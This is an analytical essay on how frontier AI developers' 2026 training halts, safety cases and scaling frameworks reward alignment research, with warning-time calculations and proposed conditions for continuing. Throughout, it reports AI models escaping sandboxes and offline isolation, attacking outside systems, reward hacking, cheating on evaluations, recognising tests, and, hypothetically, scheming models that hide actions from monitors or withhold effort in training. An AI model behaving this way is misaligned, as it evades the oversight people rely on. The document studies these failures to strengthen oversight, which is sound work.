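In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline gained limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models.

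OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found ways out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. The company fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Most of this work was on isolation and monitoring.

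OpenAI again decided for itself when it had done enough. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

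In November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted better alignment and security before training a more capable model, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

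UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved the training of sensitive models to isolated clusters, to make the weights harder to steal, and had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It also reported that smaller research runs continued, which would recover some of the lost time. If Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a republished article, is right, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could flag misuse better. That pause would then have had a different cause from the training pause, which was over alignment and security.

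The table sorts the main work that the companies reported. A dash means that they gave no specific example.

| Halt | Monitoring | Isolation | Applied alignment work | Fundamental alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Review of whole sessions | – | Tests based on failures; training to remember instructions | – |
| OpenAI's August pause and hold | Wider checks on tool use | Stronger sandboxes and network barriers | Better scoring of behaviour; honesty training | – |
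| Anthropic's February rollback and April freeze | Better review of environments | – | Repair of environments that rewarded cheating | – |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Classifier for escape attempts | Stronger sandboxes | Investigation of the models' faults | Partly, in the experiment on cheating |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | – | – | Investigation and further refinement | – |
| OpenAI's September pause | Better alerts and shutdown | No internet access; repairs | – | – |
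| Anthropic's November delay | More staff | Separate training clusters | Higher standard for the next model | – |

In November, OpenAI wrote that it was developing better ways to measure how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, and studying what affects that reliability. It didn't tie this research to ending a particular halt. The research could become fundamental, and it would help with the harder problem if the methods still worked on models more capable than their overseers.

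### Where the extra staff came from

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, while product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The moves began in April, as Fortune (2026) also reported, so the July incidents didn't cause them. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

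The effort to improve security took resources mostly from commercial work, as defenders of tripwires would hope. But Anthropic let it override other work where necessary, including research, some of which may have been alignment research. The exit criteria also gave managers a clear reason to finish security tasks.

The November delay led to a second round of staff moves. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable joined teams on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that over 100 staff were moving to safety. This helps alignment research only to the extent that these staff work on it or free alignment researchers from other duties. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also shifted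 resources towards safety during its August slowdown.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The halts of 2026 were mostly reactions to something that had already gone wrong. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier check, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

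Unlike a tripwire, this requirement would cover every frontier run of this kind. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the proposal's three technical parts. For alignment training, developers would remove tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that try to exploit their environments. They would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. They would also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning.

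For containment, developers would use models from their own training runs to attack the sandboxes and the systems around them. They would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. For monitoring, a live system would look for misaligned actions, alert someone on call and pause the run before harm occurred. The delay between the alert and the shutdown in the September incident shows why an automatic pause could help.

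Several senior managers, including research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report in Chinese. Any one of them could veto the run, but they would all work for the company that wants it to continue. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Karnofsky thought that this sort of pressure had driven much of the work under Anthropic's old policy.

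The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

How much this rewards alignment research depends on whether strong containment can make up for weak evidence of alignment. OpenAI's current practice suggests that it can. The company wrote in November that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, so it relied heavily on security and sandboxing. That is sensible for a risky experiment, but a team could then get a run approved by improving the sandbox without much improving alignment.

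### Two readings of the halts

On one reading, concerns about alignment now delay development. GPT-6.1 Astra missed its launch because of its behaviour, and Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to improve the resulting model's alignment. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", and OpenAI said that its pause hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. A manager at either company who wants to avoid another delay now has a reason to fund alignment work well before a launch.

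The other reading is that the halts reward only the repair of visible misbehaviour. In every case except the November delay, someone saw a model do something wrong or found a fault in its training. OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in November, but in the other cases the company resumed most of the work once it had repaired the fault or contained the model. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". A misaligned model that behaves well while people are watching would not give developers that reason to hold it back.

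thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe that competent operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate for superintelligence. The 2026 repairs are consistent with both claims, because they dealt with behaviour that people could recognise as wrong.

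Halts that depend on visible misbehaviour also give developers a reason to monitor less. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model because it was monitoring the people who used it, and Anthropic caught the February reward hacking because staff were looking for it. A company that looked less carefully would have found less and kept training. Unless someone else checks, the developer with the best monitoring may lose the most time.

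The first reading better explains the companies' decisions, while the second better explains most of the work that followed. The evidence for the first would be stronger if a developer had halted the training or release of a model that passed every behavioural test, because it still couldn't show that the model had the intended aims. Anthropic's November delay comes closest, since the company acted before training the model and without an incident. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, the evidence of alignment it cites for that decision will show how much it required beyond repairs and security.

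## Is it a mistake to put misuse and security first?

Putting misuse and security first is reasonable if alignment research can wait for more capable models and then finish quickly, but it is a mistake if that research takes years, because a tripwire may give only months of warning. The halts of 2026 don't show which is true, since most concerned faults that people could recognise.

### The case for the present order

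A malicious user can choose the target, buy the materials and do the laboratory work, so a model could contribute to a catastrophe without having aims of its own or being able to work alone. To cause a similar disaster by itself, a misaligned model would have to plan over a long period, get past its monitors and act through computers or people. If misuse becomes dangerous first, a company short of staff has a good reason to deal with it first.

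Some people who worry a great deal about alignment have been fairly relaxed about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most of them "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming (deliberately misleading people to gain power).

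Both wrote before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a malicious user directing them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) argues that the attack developed almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take full control. The evidence about misuse is still ambiguous. Karnofsky wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that, more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the risk from novices was high, despite running a large randomised trial. It is therefore less clear than in 2023 that misuse will become dangerous first.

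The argument for weight security doesn't depend on which danger arrives first. A thief who has the weights can undo good alignment training as well as the safeguards against misuse. Theft could also deprive a careful developer of the time it needs for alignment. For example, a developer that is a year ahead of its competitors might plan to use that year for alignment research, but it would lose its lead if a competitor stole the weights.

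Strong security also takes a long time to build. Karnofsky cites RAND's conclusion that nobody can currently achieve its highest security level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that wants to stop the most capable states from stealing its model weights can't wait until a model crosses a tripwire to start the work.

Another argument for putting misuse and security first is that companies can finish this work and check it. Karnofsky believes public goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable, as building the ASL-3 classifiers turned out to be.

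Alignment may also be easier to study later. Researchers can learn only so much about deception from a model that is too weak to deceive anyone. Karnofsky noted that some key risks may not emerge until systems are highly advanced, and Carlsmith pointed out that better models have already let researchers test ideas about deception and oversight that used to be purely theoretical. But by the time models are capable enough for some of this research, there may be little time left to do it.

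### How much warning a tripwire gives

When work on a danger should start depends on how long the work takes as well as when the danger will arrive, so work on a later danger may need to start first. Suppose misuse will become dangerous in one year and the safeguards take nine months to build. The company can wait three months before starting. If misalignment will become dangerous in three years but the research needed to prevent it takes five, the company should have started that research two years ago.

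A tripwire makes the problem worse if a company waits for it before starting. How much warning it gives depends on how fast models improve. One common measure of this is METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes people. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated in May 2026 that the time horizon at 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

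Suppose the dangerous level is three doublings past the tripwire, meaning that a dangerous model can complete tasks eight times as long as a model at the tripwire can. At four months per doubling, the company has a year. If it starts work when a model reaches the tripwire, it would finish a nine-month classifier project with three months to spare, but a five-year alignment programme four years too late.

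The table shows what happens at other speeds, still assuming three doublings and a start at the tripwire.

| Doubling time | Warning | Nine-month classifier project | Two-year research programme | Five-year research programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 months late | 1 year 6 months late | 4 years 6 months late |
| 4 months | 1 year | 3 months early | 1 year late | 4 years late |
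| 7 months | 1 year 9 months | 1 year early | 3 months late | 3 years 3 months late |
| 12 months | 3 years | 2 years 3 months early | 1 year early | 2 years late |

METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' computing spending.

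But progress may be speeding up instead. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI. METR's 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8 times. Benchmark scores measure something different from task length, but if growth in task length sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months and even the classifier project would finish late.

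The five-year programme would finish on time only if each doubling took 20 months or if, at the present pace, the tripwire came 15 doublings before the danger. The company could instead stop at the dangerous level and wait four years for the research. Few companies would choose this, because a competitor that kept going at the present pace would go through another 12 doublings in that time, and its models could complete tasks about 4,000 times as long.

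Starting early helps, but only with work that doesn't need advanced models. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads, is developing a theoretical backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail, and that work doesn't have to wait for a tripwire. If researchers can do two years of the five-year programme beforehand, but need a model at the tripwire for the other three, the programme still finishes two years late.

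### Why task length is only a rough guide to danger

Nobody knows whether danger lies three doublings past any particular tripwire. AISI wrote that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any given capability threshold. A model might give dangerous weapons advice through a series of short answers, so its time horizon would be a poor measure of that risk. For a misaligned model, the danger also depends on what it can access and how closely people watch it. Two models with the same horizon could pose very different risks if one works in a sealed environment and the other helps run the company's computers.

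Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This was because, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Recent models are well past that range, so multiples may be a fairer measure for them.

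The pace of growth in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of growth at the present pace. A company that misjudged its model's horizon by that much, but was right about the dangerous level, might have seven or 17 months of warning instead of 12.

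AI may also be improving more slowly at ordinary work than at METR's tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests favour tidy tasks whose results a computer can check. He reports that, on real work inside OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If dangerous projects are as messy as ordinary work, the warning could be longer than a year, but the five-year programme would still need five years of warning.

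### Could AI do the alignment research in time?

Defenders of putting misuse and security first can reply that alignment research won't take five years once AI systems do most of it. To fit five years of research into a one-year warning, AI would have to make the work five times as fast from the first day. If AI became useful for this research only halfway through the year, researchers would have completed six months' worth by then, and the remaining four and a half years' worth would have to go nine times as fast. If AI also doubled the pace of capability progress, the warning would fall to six months and all the research would have to go ten times as fast. If people had to do a year's worth of the work themselves at their usual speed, that part alone would fill a one-year warning.

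Whether such speeds are possible depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. The easiest research to judge has a score, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge because researchers must interpret their results, but they can settle many disagreements with another experiment. What he calls conceptual research is the hardest, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples are designing alignment methods that nobody can test yet and building an overall safety case.

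AI will probably automate work fastest where people can judge the results, because developers can train on a reliable score and notice when the model is getting worse. For this reason, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment experiments. Much of this work is fundamental by the definition used here, since it includes interpretability and tests of how weaker overseers can check stronger models. He also hopes that many automated experimenters could improve the methods for judging conceptual research, which would make that research safer to automate too.

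Carlsmith thinks this plan has "a real shot", but he describes several ways it could fail. An AI researcher could flatter the people who assess its work or cheat on their tests. If it were scheming, it could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Even if the AI researchers were good and trustworthy, a company might give them too little time or computing power. He therefore still thinks it is extremely important to restrain the growth of capabilities.

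*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026, gives some evidence of how far automation has come. In the study, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel to correct each of ten known faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score from three to five public tests. The agents shared their results and repeated this for up to 48 hours. The researchers kept one test hidden to check whether the improvement would carry over.

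The best methods improved the hidden test score for all ten faults. They closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was unequal because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

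In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. A company that could repeat this with each new model would save a lot of time. But the two models had almost the same general capability, so the experiment gives little evidence about aligning a model far more capable than its trainer.

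Both experiments measured how well agents correct faults that people have already identified and learned to score. This is applied alignment work, and it could shorten the repairs that delayed several models in 2026. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which includes much fundamental work. They also expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so each experiment will take much longer and alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

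The agents in the main experiment also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The researchers' monitor caught these attempts, and none of the winning methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

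Anthropic researchers have also tried automation on a problem closer to fundamental research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles the position of people overseeing an AI more capable than they are. The agents outperformed human researchers. This is better evidence for the defenders than the August study, but the researchers could still specify the problem clearly in advance.

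Somebody has to turn the vaguer problems into clear ones. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to take over designing and running alignment experiments fairly soon, but he groups choosing what to measure with conceptual research. Early results on that kind of work are poor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on work that calls for judgment as well as on coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models may improve quickly at this too, but a company that postpones fundamental research is betting that they will do so before they become dangerous.

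### Beliefs that justify each order

People who agree about all this evidence can still disagree about what to do first, because they expect different things about timing and difficulty.

| Belief | Reasonable order |
|---|---|
| Misuse will become dangerous well before misalignment, and alignment will take about a year once good models exist | Misuse and security first |
| Theft is likely soon and would cost careful developers their lead | Security first, to protect the time for alignment |
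| AI will soon speed up fundamental research at least as much as it speeds up capabilities | Safeguards and security first, along with ways to check the AI's research |
| Alignment will take many years, and much of the work can begin on today's models | Fundamental research now, alongside basic safeguards |
| Alignment will take longer than any warning is likely to last, even with an early start | Slow capability progress first |

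Christiano is close to the last position. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most. He wants security early even though he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about half if companies built AI as fast as they could.

The two mistakes also have different consequences. If a company starts fundamental alignment research early and the problem turns out to be easy, it has wasted some researchers' time and perhaps accepted weaker classifiers for a while. If it starts late and the problem turns out to be hard, it can't make up the lost years by hiring more people, and it must choose between a long pause and a model it can't show to be safe. Someone who sees even a one-in-five chance that alignment will take five years of research therefore has a reason to keep a substantial team working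 on it before any tripwire is reached, while other staff build the safeguards. Assigning every available researcher to misuse and security makes sense only for someone confident that alignment will be quick, or that misuse will cause a catastrophe before alignment research could help.

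## Can progress on alignment be made a condition for continuing?

A framework can require progress on alignment before a developer continues, but nobody knows how to test directly whether a model more capable than its overseers has the intended aims. Any such condition written today therefore depends on someone's judgment of incomplete evidence. A developer may be able to satisfy that person with containment or paperwork instead of progress on alignment, and if it can't, it has a strong reason to change the condition.

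### Hubinger's plan to fill in the condition later

Hubinger accepted in 2023 that the test didn't exist, and he based his defence of RSPs on its absence. He described one way things could go well, though he didn't claim to expect it. Companies would promise to stop scaling when models reached particular capabilities and to resume only after meeting safety targets. While models were weak, companies would rely almost entirely on capability evaluations, and the other conditions would mostly concern misuse and security. For models that might be capable of taking over, companies would say openly that they didn't yet know what evidence would show the models were safe.

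Governments would then turn the voluntary policies into binding rules. Meanwhile, researchers would develop understanding-based evaluations, which test whether a developer understands its model well enough to rule out hidden aims. Governments would make these compulsory for any model with the potential to take over. A developer that failed would have to stop scaling until it understood its models, and Hubinger expected this requirement to force developers to move resources from scaling to interpretability. Developers would then have a commercial reason to do alignment research, whereas critics say tripwires now reward deployment safeguards instead.

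Researchers wouldn't need to solve interpretability before making it a condition for continuing, but they would need a way to tell whether somebody had solved it. In a crude test, one team might secretly train an unwanted aim into a model and ask a second team to find it by examining the model's internals. The second team could find every planted aim and still miss one that had developed by itself during training, so a company might pass without understanding its own model.

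### What happened to the plan

Companies published frameworks, and the first conditions to take effect concerned misuse and security. GovAI notes that frameworks also became a foundation for regulation, including California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But Karnofsky wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause in certain circumstances.

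Companies later filled in part of what had been left blank. Hubinger later pointed out that Anthropic had specified the two capability thresholds for ASL-4, and had tested Claude Opus 4 before release and found it below both. For one of these thresholds, version 2.2 of the RSP required an affirmative case about misaligned goals, which version 3.0 reduced to a recommendation. A company could make that case without understanding its model. Google DeepMind still leaves its second level of instrumental reasoning open. None of the three companies' frameworks requires a model to pass an understanding-based evaluation, and during the halts of 2026 staff moved mostly to security and monitoring.

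In a 2026 comment on *responsible scaling policy v3*, Hubinger wrote that people should now put less weight on his account of how RSPs would help, because it "heavily depends on them translating into regulation", which he considered extremely unlikely. The new version of Anthropic's policy relies on transparency instead, in the hope that outsiders will compare companies' risk reports and press the weaker ones to improve. Another participant wrote that "if-then commitments are dead" and wanted campaigners to ask governments for immediate limits on AI development.

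Hubinger's explanation leaves out that governments also had no understanding-based evaluation to put in the laws he wanted, even if they had passed them.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims

The obvious substitute is a behavioural test, in which the developer puts a model in situations designed to elicit deception or sabotage and counts how often they occur. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI tried this in September 2025 on models trained not to act covertly. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 percent of tests before the training and 0.4 percent afterwards. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

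If passing an alignment test is a condition for continuing, it matters whether models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is misaligned and every aligned model passes. Suppose also that the test catches 90 percent of the misaligned models that don't recognise it and none of those that do.

| Misaligned models that recognise the tests | Chance that a model is misaligned after passing one test | After passing many similar tests |
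|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | Close to 0% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

If half the misaligned models recognise the tests, passing one test cuts the risk from 10 percent to 5.8 percent, but passing more tests like it can't bring the risk below 5.3 percent. A condition that required a longer list of passed tests would mostly reward people for writing more tests. To reduce the remaining risk, researchers would need tests that models can't recognise, or another kind of evidence.

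A model's written reasoning is one such kind, since a model that plans to deceive may write down the plan. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that this reasoning may become less informative. Developers can also damage it by training on it.

A developer could misjudge a model's future behaviour even if the model recognised no tests and wrote down everything it considered. The model might behave well because it has the intended aims, or because good behaviour has so far always served some other aim too. Both explanations predict the same test results until the model meets a situation where the aims conflict, which might happen only when it has far more power. Hubinger therefore wanted evidence from inside the model.

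### Four ways to write the condition

Four designs are meant to make alignment count in decisions about whether to continue, even without a perfect test for it. They differ most in what happens when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually will be.

| Design | When the developer may continue | If the evidence is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case on misalignment | Past the tripwire, once a judge accepts its argument | The judge decides |
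| Test still to be invented | Past the tripwire, once outside experts have approved a test and the model has passed it | Development stays stopped |
| Halt on observed misalignment | Until someone observes misalignment, and again once the developer has dealt with it | Development continues |
| Default prohibition | Only after showing that the next step is safe | Development stays stopped |

### A safety case built on debate

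Under the first design, a developer must argue that its model won't cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of its own. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what such an argument could look like. Most of the researchers behind it work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

In their example, an AI company uses a model somewhat more capable than people to do AI research, and fears that it will sabotage the work by reporting false results. Human researchers can't reliably check its answers, so the company trains it through debate. One copy of the model breaks its answer into smaller claims, and a second copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They keep dividing the disputed claim until it is simple enough for a program that imitates human judges to decide. The company rewards the copies according to the result. If the debate works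 as intended, honesty is the winning strategy, because the opponent gains by exposing a false claim.

The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good even though the players never tried the alternatives.

After training, the model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Further debates check the paper, and the company then resets the data centre. It also goes on training the model through debate for as long as it uses it. To show that the arrangement is safe, the company must defend four claims:

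- Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
- A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps that fraction below a limit, ε, while the model is in use.
- A model with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The last claim rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions between resets and ε is 0.1 percent, so the company expects one bad action per run. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a single run is roughly one in nine million. But a scheming model need not spread its errors evenly. It could behave perfectly for nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average error rate. The company therefore needs a limit that holds within each run as well as on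 average. Buhl and colleagues also require that runs can't coordinate, but concede that copies of one model might do so without communicating.

The first claim has the largest gap. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a model can avoid learning a strategy by never trying it. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument that it would rather hide from people. The company would see the model's performance level off and wrongly conclude that it was playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One of their ideas is to keep training the second copy while the first stays fixed. If the first copy's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

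The second claim also has problems. A debater might win with a false argument whose flaw would take too much computing power to find, and human judges might all make the same mistake. The researchers hoped their version of debate would solve the first problem, but they still called it an open question. They concluded that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques". The argument also works only where a few errors are tolerable, which they doubted would be true of the most dangerous systems.

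Making progress on these gaps a condition for continuing would reward fundamental research, because each gap concerns how people can supervise a model they can't check. Managers could also plan for it. For example, five people can spend a year on ways to detect a model that holds back in training, and others can tell whether they made progress.

### Cheaper ways to pass a safety case

A developer with a deadline would probably argue instead that the model isn't capable of the harm, or that monitoring and restricted access would stop it. In 2023, a commenter from Redwood Research on Hubinger's essay thought that containment of this kind could support a barely acceptable safety argument for AI of around human ability. The commenter defined "barely acceptable" as a 1 to 5 percent chance of doom a year, and thought containment quite unlikely to work for models far beyond human ability. A framework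 could therefore accept containment up to a stated capability and require evidence about the model's aims above it. Without such a limit, companies have little reason to prepare the harder argument about aims.

The other easy way to pass is to write a persuasive document. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on older safety-critical industries to criticise AI safety cases, which they say usually rely on the developer having tested the system at the end and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and passing tests is only part of the evidence. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. They propose beginning the case before development and letting it influence choices such as the training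 method. For misalignment, that would make a company consider how its training might encourage deception before it had a finished model to sell.

AI can now write safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but that a coherent one may no longer show this if AI wrote it and people reviewed it in a hurry. The paper proposes testing whether the person making the decision can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. That person would also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

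The researchers worked through this method for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent which might be scheming. They devised tests for the decision-maker but haven't yet tried them on anyone. The method also tests a different kind of understanding from the one Hubinger wanted, since an executive could fully understand a safety case that admits nobody knows what the model's aims are. That understanding would still be useful, because the executive couldn't later claim to have thought the evidence was stronger.

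Under most current frameworks, the company's own leaders judge its case for continuing. An outside judge with enough time and access to check the evidence behind that case would make it harder for a company that is safe only on paper to get approval.

### A test that outside experts must approve

A commenter on Hubinger's essay thought that a company could write a requirement for the missing test into its policy now. The policy would describe what the test must establish and name the people who judge whether a proposed test is good enough. In the commenter's example, a test would count if at least two of the alignment researchers David Krueger, Wei Dai and Abram Demski approved it. A company that reached the threshold without an approved test would have to stop.

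This design most directly rewards research into verifying a model's aims. A company can't begin to meet the condition by improving its classifiers or sandboxes, because it first has to convince sceptical people that its test measures the right thing. The design also addresses Hubinger's worry about committing to a poor test too early, since the experts can wait for a better one.

The easiest way for a company to get around this requirement is to choose experts who are likely to approve its tests, or to replace one who keeps refusing. It could also keep submitting tests until one is approved. Suppose each of the three experts independently has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly approving a weak test. At least two of them will approve it about 10 percent of the time. If the company submits five different weak tests, the chance that at least one is approved rises to about 42 percent. The policy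 would need to limit resubmissions or require the company to publish rejections, and to say who appoints a replacement when an expert resigns.

Independent experts are also hard to find. Karnofsky described this problem when he explained why Anthropic had promised outside review of its risk reports only for very capable models. Many of the company's employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. He thought government agencies probably wouldn't want to comment publicly on a particular company. Anthropic would also have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer, because it would be hard to dispute confidential details in public. Under this design a bad reviewer could stop the company altogether, so Anthropic would have even more reason to pick someone it trusts.

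### A halt when someone observes misalignment

Under the third design, the developer promises to stop if a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging its work. This requires no new test of alignment. One proposal is that companies should act as if they had made such promises in 2020, when few people would have objected to a pause if a model appeared to deceive its developers or pretend to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, so under this proposal companies should stop until safety researchers agree on what protections are necessary.

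Like the halts of 2026, a formal commitment would probably reward mostly repairs, isolation and monitoring, and would give developers a reason to look less carefully for problems. The easiest way to resume would be to train away only the behaviour that set off the halt.

A stricter condition for resuming could require the developer to explain why the misbehaviour occurred and use the explanation to predict where else it would appear. An outside group could then test those predictions in situations the developer hadn't seen. For example, a company that claimed a model attacked other systems because its training had rewarded cheating should be able to predict which other models would do the same. Correct predictions would be better evidence of progress on alignment than a falling rate of misbehaviour, and researchers would have to study causes to make them.

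Misbehavior in a controlled test could also set off the trigger, before any real incident. Developers would then have to pay for tests before anyone knew they were needed, but no one would have to be harmed first. An outside auditor would still have to check how hard the developer looked for misbehavior. No rule, however strict, can catch a misaligned model that never misbehaves where people can see it.

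### A prohibition until the developer shows safety

The last design is a default prohibition, under which a developer can't take the next step until it has shown that the step is safe, whereas a tripwire lets it continue until a test shows danger. A defender of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause, commenting on Hubinger's essay, argued that companies should have to demonstrate safety to outside organisations. The defender added that nobody should assume the prohibition would end, because it might turn out that no one could make the next systems safe.

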